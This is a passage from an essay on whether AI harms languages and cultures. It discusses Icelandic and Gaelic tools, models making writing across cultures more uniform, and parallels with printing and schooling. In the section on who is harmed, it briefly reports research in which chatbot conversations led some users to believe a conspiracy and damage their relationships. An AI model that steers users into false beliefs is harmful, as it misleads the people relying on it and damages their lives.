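Icelandic is an easier case because a state and a school system support it. Iceland has pressed for AI that works in Icelandic, and in 2025 its education ministry and Anthropic announced a pilot to give hundreds of teachers AI tools. But good tools in Icelandic don't make teenagers want to use the language with their friends. Katrín Jakobsdóttir, a former prime minister, thinks the country is doing too little, partly because young Icelanders are surrounded by English online.

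Most endangered languages have far fewer resources. *Data colonialism and indigenous languages in AI* reviews projects for Irish, Māori, Guaraní and Inuktitut, and describes achievements as well as struggles over who controls the data. A community that gives its elders' recordings to a company may lose control over how others use them.

Even a project that avoids this has to decide what to teach. The Dial's *AI Won't Protect Endangered Languages* argues that nobody can reduce a community's ways of speaking to one fixed code of words and grammar. An AI tutor in Gaelic would probably teach a standard form, and the fishing dialects that Dorian recorded in East Sutherland would have too little text to influence it. A learner in Glasgow with no other teacher would still be much better off with the tutor. Chang doesn't assume that AI can replace parents who pass on a language, and for many of the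 Arabic-speaking families in Sweden, even willing parents were not enough.

### One influence on every culture

AI may be more worrying than language shift because the same few systems influence many cultures at once. When families in Kenya take up Swahili and families in the Andes take up Spanish, the world loses small languages, but Swahili and Spanish don't become more like each other. If Kenyan and Peruvian students draft their essays with the same model, though, their essays might become more alike.

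Sahoo compares cultural diversity to biodiversity and argues that a more uniform world is less able to recover from mistakes. This argument makes most sense for ideas, because in the past a country that ignored a good idea could learn from another that had tried it. The models that Peter and colleagues tested often left out the same ideas. If officials everywhere consult models like these, perhaps no country will try the missing ideas.

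But companies in the United States and China compete to make these models, and people can ask them for more variety, as Jain and colleagues did. The danger comes more from people accepting a model's default output than from what models are able to write.

### Who would be harmed

The argument that a gradual language shift harms no one is even stronger when AI changes only how people write, because everyone keeps their language and the context of choice it gives them. The argument is much weaker when people let AI tell them what to believe. Some users in Sharma and colleagues' research became convinced of a conspiracy and damaged their relationships over it. They are worse off by almost any standard, even though they liked the conversations. But these are individuals harmed by false beliefs, and it doesn't follow that a whole culture can be harmed in the same way.

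Nowak's argument about last speakers applies to some people who write today. Suppose a man spends an evening choosing the words of a love letter, and the woman who receives it assumes that a chatbot wrote it. She understands every sentence but misses much of what he was doing. Robbins and Blundell's worry about distrust is partly about this. He is far better off than Amadeo García García, since he can tell her the truth or say the words aloud. Letters that people clearly wrote themselves may also come to mean more. If Pitcher is right, the dead could be harmed too, but only those who cared a great deal about handing on something that AI later displaced.

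The speed of change under AI reduces the non-identity problem for descendants, because some of the people affected would have existed anyway. A girl born in 2020, for example, would exist whether or not her school later gave her an AI tutor, so one can compare her life with the tutor to the life she would have had without it. The same is true of Anna, whose parents stopped speaking Emilian to her when she was two. The problem returns for the girl's grandchildren, who probably would not exist if AI had developed differently.

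Meyer's idea of a decent standard applies more easily to those grandchildren than to the descendants of Emilian speakers. It is hard to show that a decent life requires a particular heritage language, but most people would agree that it requires some ability to form one's own judgments and some say in how one's society works. People who grew up without these would fall below the standard even if they were happy. This would be a serious harm, though nobody has yet shown that AI is causing it on a large scale.

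Anyone who thinks that something of value can disappear without harming anyone will reach a mixed verdict on AI's effect on language. English written with AI is still a later form of English, as today's English is of Chaucer's, so on Cohen's view nobody has destroyed it. But Hale cared about variety, and shared models may make many languages and styles more alike. Douthat expresses this kind of regret without naming a victim in Reason's *Ross Douthat on Digital Alienation, Birth Rates, and Demographic Collapse*: "I enjoy the existence of distinctive human cultures."

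### Printing, schooling and broadcasting

A sceptic could object that these arguments would also have counted against the printing press. Printers favoured some spellings and dialects over others, schools taught a standard language to everyone, and broadcasters brought one accent into millions of homes. People adapted, and few would now give up books or schools to get the old variety back. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* places AI in this line of technologies, after writing, print, film and video.

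Part of the right reply is to accept the comparison with schooling. Schools in France helped end the everyday use of Breton in many families. The schooling was worth having, but that doesn't show that these losses were unreal or unavoidable, since the schools could have taught French without shaming anyone for speaking Breton. Likewise, AI could be well worth having and still destroy things that people could have kept without giving up much.

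Earlier media also had more complicated effects than the objection suggests. Printing spread standard spellings, but it gave readers more authors and opinions than any village had. Television seems to have changed accents less than many people expected. The American linguist William Labov found that some regional accents in the United States were growing further apart in the late twentieth century, even though people across the country watched the same programmes. The usual explanation is that people pick up speech mostly from those they talk with.

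If that explanation is right, chatbots could have more influence than television, because people do talk with them. Participants in Yakura and colleagues' picture game adopted a chatbot's words within minutes. Sahoo argues more broadly that earlier technologies shaped how people took part in culture, but AI can take part in their place. Vanmassenhove (2025), in *Losing our Tail, Again*, similarly observes that older tools helped people write, while people now have AI write for them.

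This distinction is real but not absolute. Popular novelists and newspapers also supply ready-made phrases to a large audience, and a person who copies a verse from a greetings card lets someone else do some of the writing. But a card is no help when the recipient replies, so its buyer still has to find the words for the next conversation. Some of the people in Sharma and colleagues' research no longer had to find those words themselves, because they used a chatbot.
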